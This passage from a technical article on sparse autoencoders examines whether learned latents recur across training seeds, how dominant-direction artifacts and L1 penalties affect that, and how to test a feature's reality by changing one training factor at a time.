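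An L1 penalty discourages this solution, because the activations in the example sum to 50, whereas a latent along the dominant direction would need only 10. Adding the penalty on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. Yet 73% of the top 50 were still only partly aligned with the dominant direction. The number of such latents in the dictionary grew from 65 to 1,307, and the share of them that recurred rose from 3% to 72%, so the penalty had mostly made the runs converge on the same partly aligned latents.

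A cleaner remedy was to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In every model, the ten most important latents then recurred at 1.4 to 2.0 times the rate of the whole dictionary. This agrees with the masking test by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which stable latents mattered more than unstable ones.

Good results for an SAE as a whole are even weaker evidence about its individual latents. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly frozen SAEs matched trained ones on causal editing. *Sparse Autoencoders as Implicit Diversification Regularisers for Cross-Sectional Cryptocurrency Returns* (2026) describes an effect on investment portfolios that held in all 25 combinations of seed and test period, but the 64-latent dictionaries had an average matched cosine of 0.13, compared with 0.117 for random dictionaries.

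Interventions can also check whether two matched latents have the same function. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark that judges matching methods by comparing the effects of ablating each latent and by substituting one for the other. A forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, applies a substitution test to the mismatch between model seeds described earlier. One network's SAE failed on the other's activations until a rotation aligned the two networks' activations.

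### Changing one shared cause at a time

In a practical design, the researcher first measures how often the feature recurs when only the seed changes. The researcher then changes one suspected cause, trains with several seeds again, and compares the two rates. If the network itself has to be retrained, features should be compared by their activations on the same text, not by their decoder directions. Finally, the researcher repeats the ablation in each version, with matched-random controls.

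| What changes | If the feature and its effect survive | If the feature disappears |
|---|---|---|
| SAE training text | It isn't a quirk of the first sample | The first sample had an oddity, or the new one has too few examples of the pattern |
| Tokenizer | It doesn't depend on where the text is cut | It reflects token boundaries, but is still a true feature if ablating it in the original network has the predicted effect |
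| Network's optimizer | It doesn't depend on Adam | Training produced it, as with the outlier dimensions. If the new network performs equally well, the task doesn't require it |
| Sparsity level | It probably isn't a mixture forced by too few active latents | A direction that drifts steadily with L0 suggests mixing, while a split into narrower latents suggests a change of detail |
| SAE architecture | No single design is responsible | One design created it, or the other can't represent it |

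Changing the amount of text along with its source would make the first test hard to interpret, because agreement depends heavily on quantity. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction quality came close to the reference's much sooner, as in Liu's experiment.

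Existing comparisons of models with different tokenizers don't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Cho and colleagues found that 24% of GPT-2's single-word latents had a counterpart with a similar description in a Gemma model, but the two models differ in far more than their tokenizers. A proper test would train the same network twice on the same text, with a different tokenizer each time.

The architecture row is the hardest to interpret. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every SAE design builds in assumptions about how a network encodes concepts, and that these limit what the SAE can detect. A real feature can therefore disappear when the design changes. Artifacts can also persist, because most designs share the sparse-reconstruction objective, and *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* traces merged and split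 features to that objective.

Such a test can greatly raise the odds that a recurring feature is real. In the first section's mixed example, those odds stayed at 2 to 1 no matter how many seeds the researcher added. Suppose a change in sparsity level preserves 80% of true features but only 10% of the artifacts that the old level caused. If the old level caused all the remaining artifacts, a feature that survives the change has odds of 16 to 1. If it caused only half of them, and the other half survive as often as true features do, the odds are about 3.6 to 1, and the next step is to change another possible cause of artifacts.
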